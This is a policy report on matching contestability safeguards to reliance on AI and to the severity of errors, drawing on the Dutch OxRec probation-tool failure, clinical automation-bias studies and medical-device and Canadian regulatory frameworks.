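# Matching Contestability Safeguards to AI Reliance in Clinical, Court and Transport Decisions

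## What it means to contest an AI decision, and why safeguards should vary

Contestability is the degree to which people can challenge an AI-influenced decision and get it corrected. A radiologist who rejects a computer's reading of a scan is contesting it, and so is a defendant who disputes a risk score in court. People appealed and complained about human decisions long before AI, but AI adds two problems. One faulty system can make the same mistake in thousands of cases, and the people who receive an AI's output often cannot see how it was produced.

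### A wrong risk score and the people who could challenge it

In 2018 the Dutch probation service began to use OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that uses thirteen facts about a person, including age, sex and drug use, to calculate the probability of reoffending within two years. It also returns a label of low, medium or high. Probation officers use the result when they advise prosecutors and judges. The Dutch justice inspectorate later examined the program code and reported that the software had never produced a correct probability (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*). The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also gave drug problems too little weight and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

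The inspectorate estimated by simulation that these faults put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. The simulation covered all possible combinations of answers, so the 21% is not a count of real suspects. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds the figure up to about a quarter and reports that the tool is used some 44,000 times a year. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputes how much the finding matters. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Fazel blamed the local software, which the developers had no part in, and put the average difference in predicted risk at about 1 percent. But a small average difference can still leave many people in the wrong category, because the line between medium and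 high is at 50% and a shift of two points moves a person from 49% to above it.

When the software labelled a suspect who was not in custody as high risk, but the correct formula gave medium risk, three kinds of party could have contested the label.

The professional who uses the system is the nearest person who could contest its output. Probation officers could depart from the OxRec score if they gave reasons, but they had very little to base those reasons on because their screens did not show how much each factor had counted. They also heard on an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

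The person affected could object too. Every advisory report printed the probability and the label, so both reached the courtroom, and the inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate. A defence lawyer could have corrected a wrong fact or asked the judge to give the score no weight. Finding the swapped formulas would have been harder. An expert could in principle have recalculated the score from the formulas the developers had published in a scientific journal, but only a client with money and a specific suspicion would have paid for that.

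The inspectorate, an outside body, had the code, its version history and the design documents, which the other two lacked. It told the probation service's directors of its first findings in July 2025, and the service announced a pause in February 2026. Outsiders without such powers had less effect. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in print that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling. The service concluded that there was no discrimination and took no measures.

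The inspectorate's challenge got the system stopped, but the inspectorate did not study how the wrong scores had affected officers' advice or judges' rulings. Stopping the system does not by itself help a suspect already sentenced on a false label.

### Contestability, explanation and recourse

Two neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with contestability. An *explanation* tells people why a system produced its output. *Recourse*, in the sense that computer scientists give the word, is a person's ability to get a different result next time by changing their own situation. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, trace that sense to Berk Ustun and colleagues, whose software lists the changes that would flip a model's prediction. (Lawyers use "recourse" more broadly, for putting a wrong right, for instance through compensation.)

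The mislabelled suspect shows how much the three differ. An explanation would have listed unemployment, a poor neighbourhood and drug use as the factors behind the score, accurately describing a faulty calculation. Recourse would have meant advice to find work and stop taking drugs, which may be sound but assumes the present score is right. Only a challenge that can lead to a new score addresses the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) draws this distinction by arguing that, in addition to information, people need a channel for demanding intervention and correction.

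European law also distinguishes between contesting a decision and having it explained. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions in which a person takes part, but it grants a right to an explanation only.

Explanation still matters, because a person who doesn't know why a decision went against them has few grounds to challenge it. Lyons and colleagues call it an enabler. But challengers do not always need it. For example, the inspectorate found the swapped formulas without explaining any individual's score.

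Research on contesting AI decisions has moved from reviewing decisions afterwards towards building systems that people can challenge from the start. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Most submissions treated contestation as something that happens after a decision, through the complaints offices, ombudsmen and courts that already review human decisions. Lyons and colleagues doubted that this was enough, and their main evidence was Australia's robodebt scheme. For four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns by computer and sent debt notices automatically, leaving recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some recipients won at a tribunal on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but it continued until a class action led the government to concede that it was unlawful.

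Individual appeals and outside inspections cannot replace each other. Appeals against Robodebt in Australia corrected individual debts, but the system kept running. The Dutch system stopped after an outside inspection, which left past cases unchanged.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* recounts how Kars Alfrink and colleagues extended contestability in 2022 to a system's whole life, from the first business case to monitoring after launch. They paired technical features, such as a means of requesting human review, with working practices, such as oversight by third parties. In the OxRec case, for example, comparing the new software with the published formula on a handful of test cases in 2018 would have revealed the swap before any suspect received a score.

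### The matrix of reliance and contestability

None of this settles how much contestability a given system needs. The most direct attempt at that question came in June 2025, when Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, crossed three levels of AI reliance with three levels of contestability. Reliance in their scheme depends on whether people could do the task without the machine. Each of the nine cells describes a typical scenario, with the safeguards that belong to it and some examples. In shortened form:

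| AI reliance | Low contestability | Medium contestability | High contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic transparency and a chance to question the result (library book sorting) | Clearer explanations, feedback channels, escalation (question-answering bots) | Detailed logs, stated reasons, formal disputes (automated grading with appeals) |
| Medium | Internal review or simple error reports (plagiarism checkers) | Explanations for users, a way to challenge or appeal (screening of job applications) | Real-time override, users' feedback, improvement from past challenges (credit scoring, radiology AI with clinician override) |
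| High | Little or no way to object (high-frequency trading bots) | Expert oversight, guided review, limited intervention (mortgage approval, radiology assistants with review) | Real-time override, external audit, published outcomes of challenges (self-driving cars, sentencing aids, medical diagnostics) |

Requirements accumulate from left to right within a row, so a medium-reliance system that aims for high contestability must also meet the requirements in the two cells to the left. They do not accumulate down the columns, because Moreira and colleagues treat each row as independent. Oddly, this means that a system that moves from low to high reliance is not required to keep its old safeguards, and in the left-hand column it can end up with fewer.

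The bottom right cell contains the most demanding safeguards: real-time override, which lets a person stop or change an AI action before it causes harm; external audit by a body independent of both the developer and the user; and public reporting of how challenges turned out. Moreira and colleagues reserve this cell for settings in which an error could be catastrophic.

The matrix is a useful catalogue of safeguards, but it gives incomplete guidance on choosing among them. Its columns are levels of contestability, not severity, and Moreira and colleagues tell users to start from the "desired contestability level". A hospital must therefore already know how contestable its system should be, which is what it wanted to find out. The paper's criteria include safeguards in proportion to risk and to dependence on AI, but there is no rule for matching a level of risk to a column.

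The examples show the effect of this gap. Radiology AI appears under medium reliance with high contestability and again under high reliance with medium contestability, while "medical diagnostics" is in the top cell. Credit scoring is an example of high contestability in the matrix, but in the same paper's case study it is classed as "medium risk", as though risk and contestability were one scale. OxRec is also hard to place. It resembles the sentencing aids in the high-reliance row, but probation officers can assess a suspect without a computer, which points to lower reliance by the paper's definition. The cell for high reliance and low contestability contains trading bots and deepfake generators, with a note that so little contestability is generally undesirable where the impact is high, so the cell describes how some systems are and can hardly be advice on how to build them.

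So the matrix describes scenarios, but working out what a particular system needs takes a further step. The rest of the report provides that step, using a measure of how heavily the decision relies on AI and a rating of how bad an error could be.

### Why one rule for every system fails

The first reason to scale safeguards is that they take time and money. If a second officer spent an hour rechecking every OxRec score, 44,000 scores a year would require about 26 full-time staff. In submissions to the Australian consultation, Adobe warned that a duty to review decisions internally could be a heavy burden on small businesses. Others pointed to the expense of going to court and to overworked legal aid organisations, and a research group at the University of New South Wales asked whether a rush of objections would block decision-making altogether. Delays harm the people who appeal as well as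 the office handling the appeals.

A single rule for all AI systems would be too strict for some and too weak for others. If it were strict enough for a sentencing aid, a library would have to commission an outside audit of its book-sorting software, and would probably go back to sorting by hand. A rule designed for the library would give a defendant only a feedback form. A rule in between, such as a right of appeal for everyone, can also be inadequate. Robodebt had a right of appeal, which was enough for an occasional mistake but much too weak for a scheme that produced unlawful debts in bulk, many of them for people who never appealed. Moreira and colleagues apply the same reasoning to low-stakes systems. A personalised news feed did poorly on their Contestability Assessment Score, a separate measure of how open a system is to challenge, and they judged the low score appropriate because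 so little was at stake.

Safeguards also need to differ in kind. A stop button would have added nothing to OxRec, because the score could take effect only through an officer and then a judge. An appeal cannot help a passenger whose car is about to hit a wall. Lyons and colleagues conclude that no single contestation process will fit all contexts.

One objection to scaling safeguards with reliance on AI, raised in submissions to the Australian consultation, is that a person wrongly refused a benefit has the same grievance whether a clerk or a computer refused it, so the same protections should apply. This is a convincing argument for a minimum that everyone gets, but a weaker one against adding more protections where people rely heavily on a system. In those cases, people are less likely to catch the system's errors before the decision takes effect, and a fault in shared software affects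 everyone it scores.

The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that whoever rates the system may have reasons to rate it low. The Dutch probation service held that OxRec was not an AI system, because it does not keep learning as it runs, and so made no preparations for the AI Act. The inspectorate classed the same tool as a high-risk AI system. Any scheme that ties duties to a rating invites this kind of dispute, which is a reason to base the rating on evidence that an outsider can check.

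For OxRec, the most important part of that evidence is missing. In answers that the Dutch justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026) gave in March, the probation service maintained that its algorithms are not decisive and serve as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgement. The inspectorate saw a risk that officers adopt the score too readily, but it did not study how far the score had shaped their advice, so it is unclear which description is right.

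## Measuring how heavily a decision relies on AI

AI reliance is how far the outcome of a decision depends on the AI output. The probation service's "mirror" description and the inspectorate's worry that officers adopt the score too readily are rival claims about this reliance. Reliance is low when people reach their own judgement and treat the output as one of several factors. It is medium when a person decides but the output usually settles the matter. It is high when the output takes effect without independent human judgement, or when people could not decide without it.

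Before a system goes live, an organisation can estimate reliance from the task, the system's formal powers or the other evidence available. Once the system is running, the organisation can also measure what people do with the output.

### Whether people could do the task without AI

In Moreira and colleagues' matrix, low reliance covers tasks that people could do without advanced computation, such as basic scheduling. Medium reliance covers tasks in which software helps but people can still follow and manage the work. High reliance covers tasks that people could not perform "at scale or speed" without AI.

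This measure is easy to apply before anyone buys a system, and it identifies a real danger, since people can't sensibly overrule an output if nobody can do the work. But the results are unstable. The paper names radiology AI in two cells, one with medium reliance and one with high. Its case study then rates software that helps radiologists read chest X-rays as high for both reliance and risk, which in effect puts it in a third cell, the most demanding one. Radiologists read chest X-rays for decades before such software existed, so at first sight reliance on the case-study system should not count as high.

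Much of the difficulty comes from the words "at scale or speed". A hospital with twenty radiologists could carry on without the software, but a hospital with one radiologist and the same number of scans could not. Reliance on the same software therefore depends partly on staffing, so it cannot be determined from a list of applications. The measure also misses habit, because radiologists who can read a scan unaided may still stop doing so.

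### What the system has authority to do

Moreira and colleagues also include a scale of autonomy adapted from one by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step 0 the person does everything, and the machine's authority grows over the next ten steps. At step 1 the system offers suggestions, and at step 3 it proposes a single action that a person must approve. At step 4 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a time limit. At step 6 it acts and then informs people, and at step 10 nobody can oversee it or intervene.

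Up to step 3, nothing happens until a person agrees, but from step 4 onwards the output takes effect if the person does nothing. People do nothing for many reasons, including being busy elsewhere. A system at step 4 or above should therefore count as high reliance unless its users can show that someone examines each action in the time allowed.

The scale is of little help below that line. OxRec belongs at step 1 because officers write the advice and may depart from the score, and it would stay there whether they copied every score or ignored them all. Moreira and colleagues leave the autonomy level out of their Contestability Assessment Score and use it only as background for comparing systems.

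### How much other evidence there is

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines *model influence* as the contribution of the AI evidence relative to the other evidence that bears on the question. A separate rating covers the consequences of a wrong decision, and the two ratings together give the risk of using the model.

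The FDA guidance illustrates this with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant was observed for 24 hours after a dose, but the results showed that some were at low risk. For the next trial, the company proposes using an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants rated low risk would go home after the dose and be monitored as outpatients. The model's prediction alone would determine who goes home, so the FDA rates the model's influence as high. It also rates the consequence of a wrong decision as high, because a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

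In a second example, a factory uses AI to judge from images whether each vial of Drug B, an injectable, holds the right volume. The FDA rates the AI's influence as low because staff also independently measure the volume in a representative sample from every batch.

Of the measures available in advance, model influence comes closest to the definition of reliance. Its weakness is that people estimate it from the design, which shows what evidence is available but not what evidence anyone will use. The guidance offers no formula for weighing that evidence and leaves it to expert judgement. Even in the vial example, reliance on the AI can be higher than the rating suggests. Sampling can reveal a camera system that has gone wrong across a whole batch, but an underfilled vial outside the sample still leaves the factory based on the AI output alone.

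The guidance also has little formal force. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page from its drug centre, still called it a draft in June 2026, and Drug Discovery News listed it as pending in July. No final version seems to have followed, and even a final version would not bind companies. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

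### What people do when they disagree with the AI

Once a system is in use, the share of final decisions that match the AI output can be a misleading measure of reliance. Suppose a clinician records a first judgement in each of 1,000 cases before seeing the AI output. The two match in 900 cases. In the other 100, the clinician adopts the AI output 70 times and keeps the first judgement 30 times. The final decisions then match the AI output in 970 cases, or 97%, although the clinician changed the first judgement in only 70.

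Someone who saw only the 97% might conclude that the clinician defers to the machine almost totally, or that the two simply reach the same answers. The *switch rate* tells these apart. Among cases where a person's own first judgement differed from the AI output, it is the share in which the person adopted the output, which here is 70 out of 100. Three clinicians with the same final agreement can have very different switch rates:

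| Clinician | First judgement matches the AI | Switches to the AI output | Final agreement | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 970 of 1,000 | 0 of 30 | 97% | 0% |
| B (the example) | 900 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | 97% | 70% |
| C | 700 of 1,000 | 270 of 300 | 97% | 90% |

The switch rate is (*F* − *M*) / (1 − *M*), where *M* is the share of first judgements that match the AI's output and *F* is the share of final decisions that match it. This formula assumes that nobody first agrees with the AI and then moves away from it. For clinician B, the switch rate is (0.97 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0.70.

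For example, a switch rate below 25% could count as low reliance, 25% to 75% as medium and above 75% as high. No study establishes these boundaries, and a hospital or court could defend others. Clinician B falls in the medium band, but with only 100 disagreements the margin of error runs from about 60% to 78%, so the true rate could be high. With ten disagreements the figure would be nearly useless, so measurement has to run longer where people and the AI rarely disagree.

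A system that acts without anyone's judgement, or does work that people cannot do, has no meaningful switch rate, but reliance on it is still rated high. Before launch there is no behaviour to count, so the rating has to start from a pilot or from model influence. The switch rate can replace that estimate once records exist.

Measuring the switch rate requires people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI output. This takes time, and some systems don't allow it, such as software that marks growths on the screen during a live examination. People who know that an AI output is coming may also make a careless first judgement, which produces more disagreements and more switches. An average switch rate can also hide a much higher rate in some cases, such as those at the end of a night shift.

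### When following the AI is right

A high switch rate shows dependence, which may be sensible. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, so either clinician B or the AI is right whenever they disagree, and suppose the AI is right in 80 of the 100 disagreements. A clinician who never switched to the AI's answer would get 20 of those cases right, and one who always switched would get 80. Clinician B, who switched 70 times, would get 90 right if every switch was to a correct answer, but only 50 if the switches included all 20 of the AI's errors. The switch rate is 70% either way, so the records also need to show who was right in each case.

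Trials suggest that doctors often fail to get the full benefit of good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, on managing patients' care, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores but made them slower, and doctors with GPT-4 were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. In the third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), AI help improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion, but doctors with AI again did not clearly beat the AI alone. If doctors had caught the AI's errors and accepted its correct answers, the pairs would have done better than either alone. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and this probably raises the switch rate that would serve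 patients best.

A clinician who follows an AI system nine times out of ten relies on it heavily, even when the system performs better than the clinician and following it is the right choice. The clinician will then catch few of the AI's remaining errors, so patients need protection that doesn't depend on the clinician disagreeing.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can appear in records as a change from a correct first judgement to a wrong AI output. Two 2026 studies of pathologists counted these changes and found very different results.

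In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers checked whether each estimate was above or below a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The researchers classed these 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the resulting errors larger. These figures are plain counts because the filtered data no longer suited the planned statistical tests.

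The 7% looks small partly because the 560 include cases in which the expert and the AI agreed from the start. Experts changed their minds 67 times, and 57% of those changes were for the worse.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a randomised crossover trial, in which the same pathologists worked both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%), so the pathologists had few errors to adopt. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of these (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These 12 equal one in ten of the AI's errors, so the 0.2% rate is unlikely to hold in a hospital with a less accurate system.

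AI can improve average performance and still lead people to rely on it when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based study of physicians, found both effects. Explanations do not reliably protect people either. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

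### Loss of skill

People's ability to work without AI can change after they start using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on randomly chosen days, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided.

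The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and used existing records. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45% against 38%), which would raise it. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, though these were rare in both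 periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, treats the result as an early signal and lists seasonal variation and trends over time among other possible explanations.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

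Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the AI too little to lose any skill, since it did not raise their detection rate. For trainees, the effect might even be positive. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures in the later work of doctors who had trained with AI, but covered only six doctors.

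A hospital can copy the Polish arrangement by keeping some days without AI and comparing results on those days with results from before AI was introduced. If performance on those days falls, reliance may be rising even though the software and official procedure haven't changed. The switch rate alone could miss this, because doctors whose unaided judgement has worsened may disagree with the AI more often while switching at the same rate.

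### Reviewers who review in name only

An organisation can lower its reliance rating without relying less on AI by adding a person at the end of the process. Suppose the company testing Drug A adds a doctor who signs each list of participants to send home. The system then moves to step 3 on the autonomy scale, because a person approves every action. But if the doctor sees only the model's list, without the laboratory values, the signature adds no evidence and model influence stays the same, even though the doctor's opinion looks like a second source. Model influence fell for Drug B because the staff who measure vials obtain their own result.

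This can happen without intent to mislead, for instance when a careful reviewer works faster as cases pile up. But organisations also have a motive to mislead, because a lower rating brings fewer duties. In Europe, an organisation might also hope that a reviewer's signature takes a decision outside Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers only certain fully automated decisions.

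Ordinary records can show how heavily a reviewer relies on AI. A reviewer who signs 300 cases in a 7.5-hour day has, on average, 90 seconds for each. Access logs show whether the reviewer opened the underlying file or only the AI result, and time stamps show whether the reviewer's first judgement came before or after that result. Case notes show whether the reviewer ever departed from the AI result, and whether a manager then reversed the change.

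Without first judgements, a low number of overrides is weak evidence of reliance, because a careful reviewer of an excellent system would also override it rarely. If nobody recorded first judgements, an inspector can ask the reviewers to judge a random sample of past cases with the AI output hidden. Suppose their answers differ from the AI's in 10% of the sample, but in daily work they override it in only 0.5% of cases. *M* is then 0.90 and *F* is 0.995, which implies a switch rate of 95%. Reviewers who give up their own view that often rely heavily on the AI, whatever their job title. The estimate is rough, since people may take more care in a test than in daily work. Even so, Dutch probation officers could do the same with old case files, and the result would indicate how often they changed their minds because of the "mirror".

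## Rating the severity of errors and assigning a tier

Reliance affects how easily an AI error reaches the final decision, but not how much damage the error then does. A librarian who accepts every suggestion from a cataloguing program relies on AI as heavily as a judge who accepts every risk score, though defendants need far more protection than readers. An organisation therefore also has to rate severity, or how bad an error could be, as low, moderate or severe. Together, the two ratings indicate a tier, which is a set of minimum safeguards.

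### How bad an error could be

Raters have to start from a particular error, because most systems can go wrong in more than one direction. A risk score that is too high can keep a defendant in custody, and one that is too low can lead a court to release someone who then attacks a neighbour. Raters should pick the worst error that could plausibly happen in ordinary use, and should count the neighbour's injury as much as the defendant's lost liberty. Nearly every system would look harmless if rated on its average error, and lethal if rated on the worst error imaginable.

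Raters base a provisional rating on the size of the harm to one person and whether anyone can undo it. Low severity covers small losses that a correction fully repairs, such as a library fine for a book the reader had returned. Moderate severity covers larger losses that a correction mostly repairs, such as a benefit that stops for a month. Death, lasting injury and loss of liberty are severe. Raters also need to consider what happens in the time a correction takes. A government can repay a wrongly stopped benefit in full, but a family that lost its flat while waiting does not get the flat back.

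Three further factors can raise the provisional rating, including how quickly an error causes harm. A wrong entry on a waiting list may do no harm for weeks, while a wrong dose from an automated pump acts within minutes, before the patient or a nurse can object.

Raters should count everyone a single fault could affect before somebody stops it, which may take years. Suppose 100 caseworkers handle 100 claims each and wrongly refuse 1% of them. They make 100 bad refusals for unrelated reasons, and a second caseworker would decide many of those claims differently. Now suppose a program wrongly refuses everyone who had two employers in a year. A second office with the same program would repeat every one of those refusals, and the total depends only on how many such people apply before the fault is stopped.

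Raters also need to ask whether the victim would notice the error. Someone whose benefit stops knows at once, but a patient whose scan the software wrongly clears goes home reassured, and a defendant can read a "high risk" label and see no sign that the software used the wrong formula. Errors that victims don't notice last longer and don't lead to complaints, and managers can easily mistake the lack of complaints for good performance.

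A workable rule is to raise the provisional rating by one level if speed, spread or invisibility would make the harm clearly worse than it looks from a single case. A wrong debt notice rates as moderate for one person, but Australia's robodebt scheme rates as severe because it sent such notices in bulk. A book-sorting machine can misplace thousands of books in seconds and still rate low, because neither the speed nor the number makes the loss serious.

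Likelihood is missing from this list, although risk assessors usually multiply the size of a harm by its probability. The reliance rating already covers part of that probability. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer who would otherwise have decided all of those cases correctly adopts the AI output in 70% of them. Wrong outputs then determine 1.4% of all decisions. If the reviewer adopts the output in only 20% of them, the figure falls to 0.4%. The other part of the probability is how often the AI is wrong. That figure usually comes from the developer's own tests, and a good test record should not lower the severity rating. OxRec's developers had published their formulas in a scientific journal, but the Dutch software still never produced a correct probability.

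### The medical device regulators' categories

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, has paired two ratings in this way since 2014. Its framework, *Software as a Medical Device*, sorts software into four categories, of which IV has the greatest impact on patients:

| Patient's situation | Information serves to treat or diagnose | Information drives clinical management | Information informs clinical management |
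|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. Software that "drives" management guides the next step, such as by sorting patients for further tests, while software that "informs" management only adds to what the clinician knows. The forum's category IV examples include software that analyses brain images to decide treatment for an acute stroke. Some strokes come from a clot and others from bleeding, and a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding.

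The seriousness of the situation combines the size, permanence and speed of harm, which suits medicine, where the three tend to rise together. It gives no separate weight to how many patients the same fault affects or whether they would notice it.

The other axis resembles reliance, but it depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Like the FDA's model influence, it describes a design, not actual use. If a company sells a program to inform doctors and the doctors come to treat its output as the diagnosis, the category does not change. Under the forum's 2025 document, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, manufacturers are to describe more fully what the software is for and how it works, and then derive its particular risks from that description. A fuller description makes an understated purpose easier to spot, but only records from the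 clinic can show how doctors use the output.

### From two ratings to a tier

The table below does the same for AI reliance and severity. It is this report's own illustration. No regulator has adopted it, and an organisation may have good reasons to change a cell.

| Severity | Low reliance | Medium reliance | High reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Moderate | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
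| Severe | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |

The tiers are cumulative, so a system in Tier 3 also needs everything in Tiers 1 and 2:

| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Logs; a channel for reporting errors |
| 2 | Notice that AI played a part; reasons for the decision; human review on request |
| 3 | Override before the decision takes effect; periodic external audit; published totals of challenges and their results |
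| 4 | Tested real-time override or an automatic safe state; audit before launch and after major changes; detailed public reporting; a power to suspend the system |

Tier 1 costs little, and every higher tier depends on it, because nobody can review a decision or measure a switch rate without a record of what the system produced. Tier 2 gives the affected person something to act on. From Tier 3 onwards, protection no longer depends on that person noticing a problem, because a professional can block the output and an outside body examines the system on a schedule.

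Tier 4 is for systems that can cause severe harm without a person first making an independent judgement. Where people are too slow to intervene, an automatic safe state replaces the manual override. For example, an infusion pump might drop to a minimal dose and sound an alarm. The power to suspend the system should belong to someone whose budget and targets do not depend on it.

This table assigns severe harms to at least Tier 2 and low-severity harms to at most Tier 2. Even Tier 2 safeguards can be simple. For example, a library returns machine that registers books and issues fines without staff combines high reliance with low severity, which places it in Tier 2. The library could meet that tier with a sign on the machine, a printed reason for each fine and a librarian who can cancel the fine.

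OxRec's tier depends heavily on its reliance rating. A false label can contribute to a loss of liberty, so its errors are rated severe. If the probation service is right that the score is only a "mirror", reliance is low and the system belongs in Tier 2. If officers usually adopt the score, it belongs in Tier 3 and needs periodic audits. If they almost always adopt it, it belongs in Tier 4. When the evidence is missing, as it is here, it is safer to assume the highest reliance rating that the evidence does not exclude. This also gives the organisation a reason to collect records that could lower the rating.

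### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has graded safeguards by impact since 2019, under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers systems that decide alone and systems that give an officer a score or summary before the officer decides. It also covers simple rules and statistical formulas if they assist or replace human judgement. The Dutch probation service's argument that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning would therefore fail in Canada. A system that only checks an age limit fixed in regulations is outside the scope because it involves no judgement.

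Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system and again before launch. The score places the system at one of four levels, which determines the department's duties. The government amended and renumbered the Directive in 2025, so older summaries can be out of date. In the table below, the peer review duties come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which uses the new numbering. The duties on human decisions, explanation and approval come from *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the government's consultation draft of the amendments, so the adopted wording may differ in detail.

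| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none, brief, easy to reverse | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | High, hard to reverse, possibly ongoing | Very high, irreversible, perpetual |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with independent reports |
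| Human decision | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | Public account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for each refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

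The duties increase unevenly from level to level. People refused a benefit gain the most at Level II, where they start to receive individual reasons. At Level III, the software can no longer make the decision alone. Level IV requires a second expert report and approval from outside the department, by the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

The peer review partly addresses the concern that whoever rates a system has an incentive to rate it low. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience, and they first check the department's answers and confirm the level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. The department publishes the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

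The department picks the reviewers, and the guide lists payment for a review among the possible conflicts of interest that reviewers must disclose. A bigger gap is that Level I, the bottom of the scale, requires no peer review, so a department that wrongly places its system there also avoids the experts who would check the placement.

The 2024 draft of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* would also require departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to correct problems. This duty, which was not in the 2023 text, is directly relevant to reliance.

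### How 130 points become Level III

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version of May 2026, has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points. The risk points come from six areas:

| Area | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 8 | 4.7% |
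| Impact | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | 169 | 100% |

Suppose a project scores 130 out of 169 risk points, or 76.9%, which is just inside Level IV. The mitigation questions cover matters such as data quality, privacy, audit trails and consultation, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that scores at least 80% of them (62 points or more) may deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction would lower the project's score to 130 × 0.85 = 110.5 points, which is 65.4% of 169 and well inside Level III.

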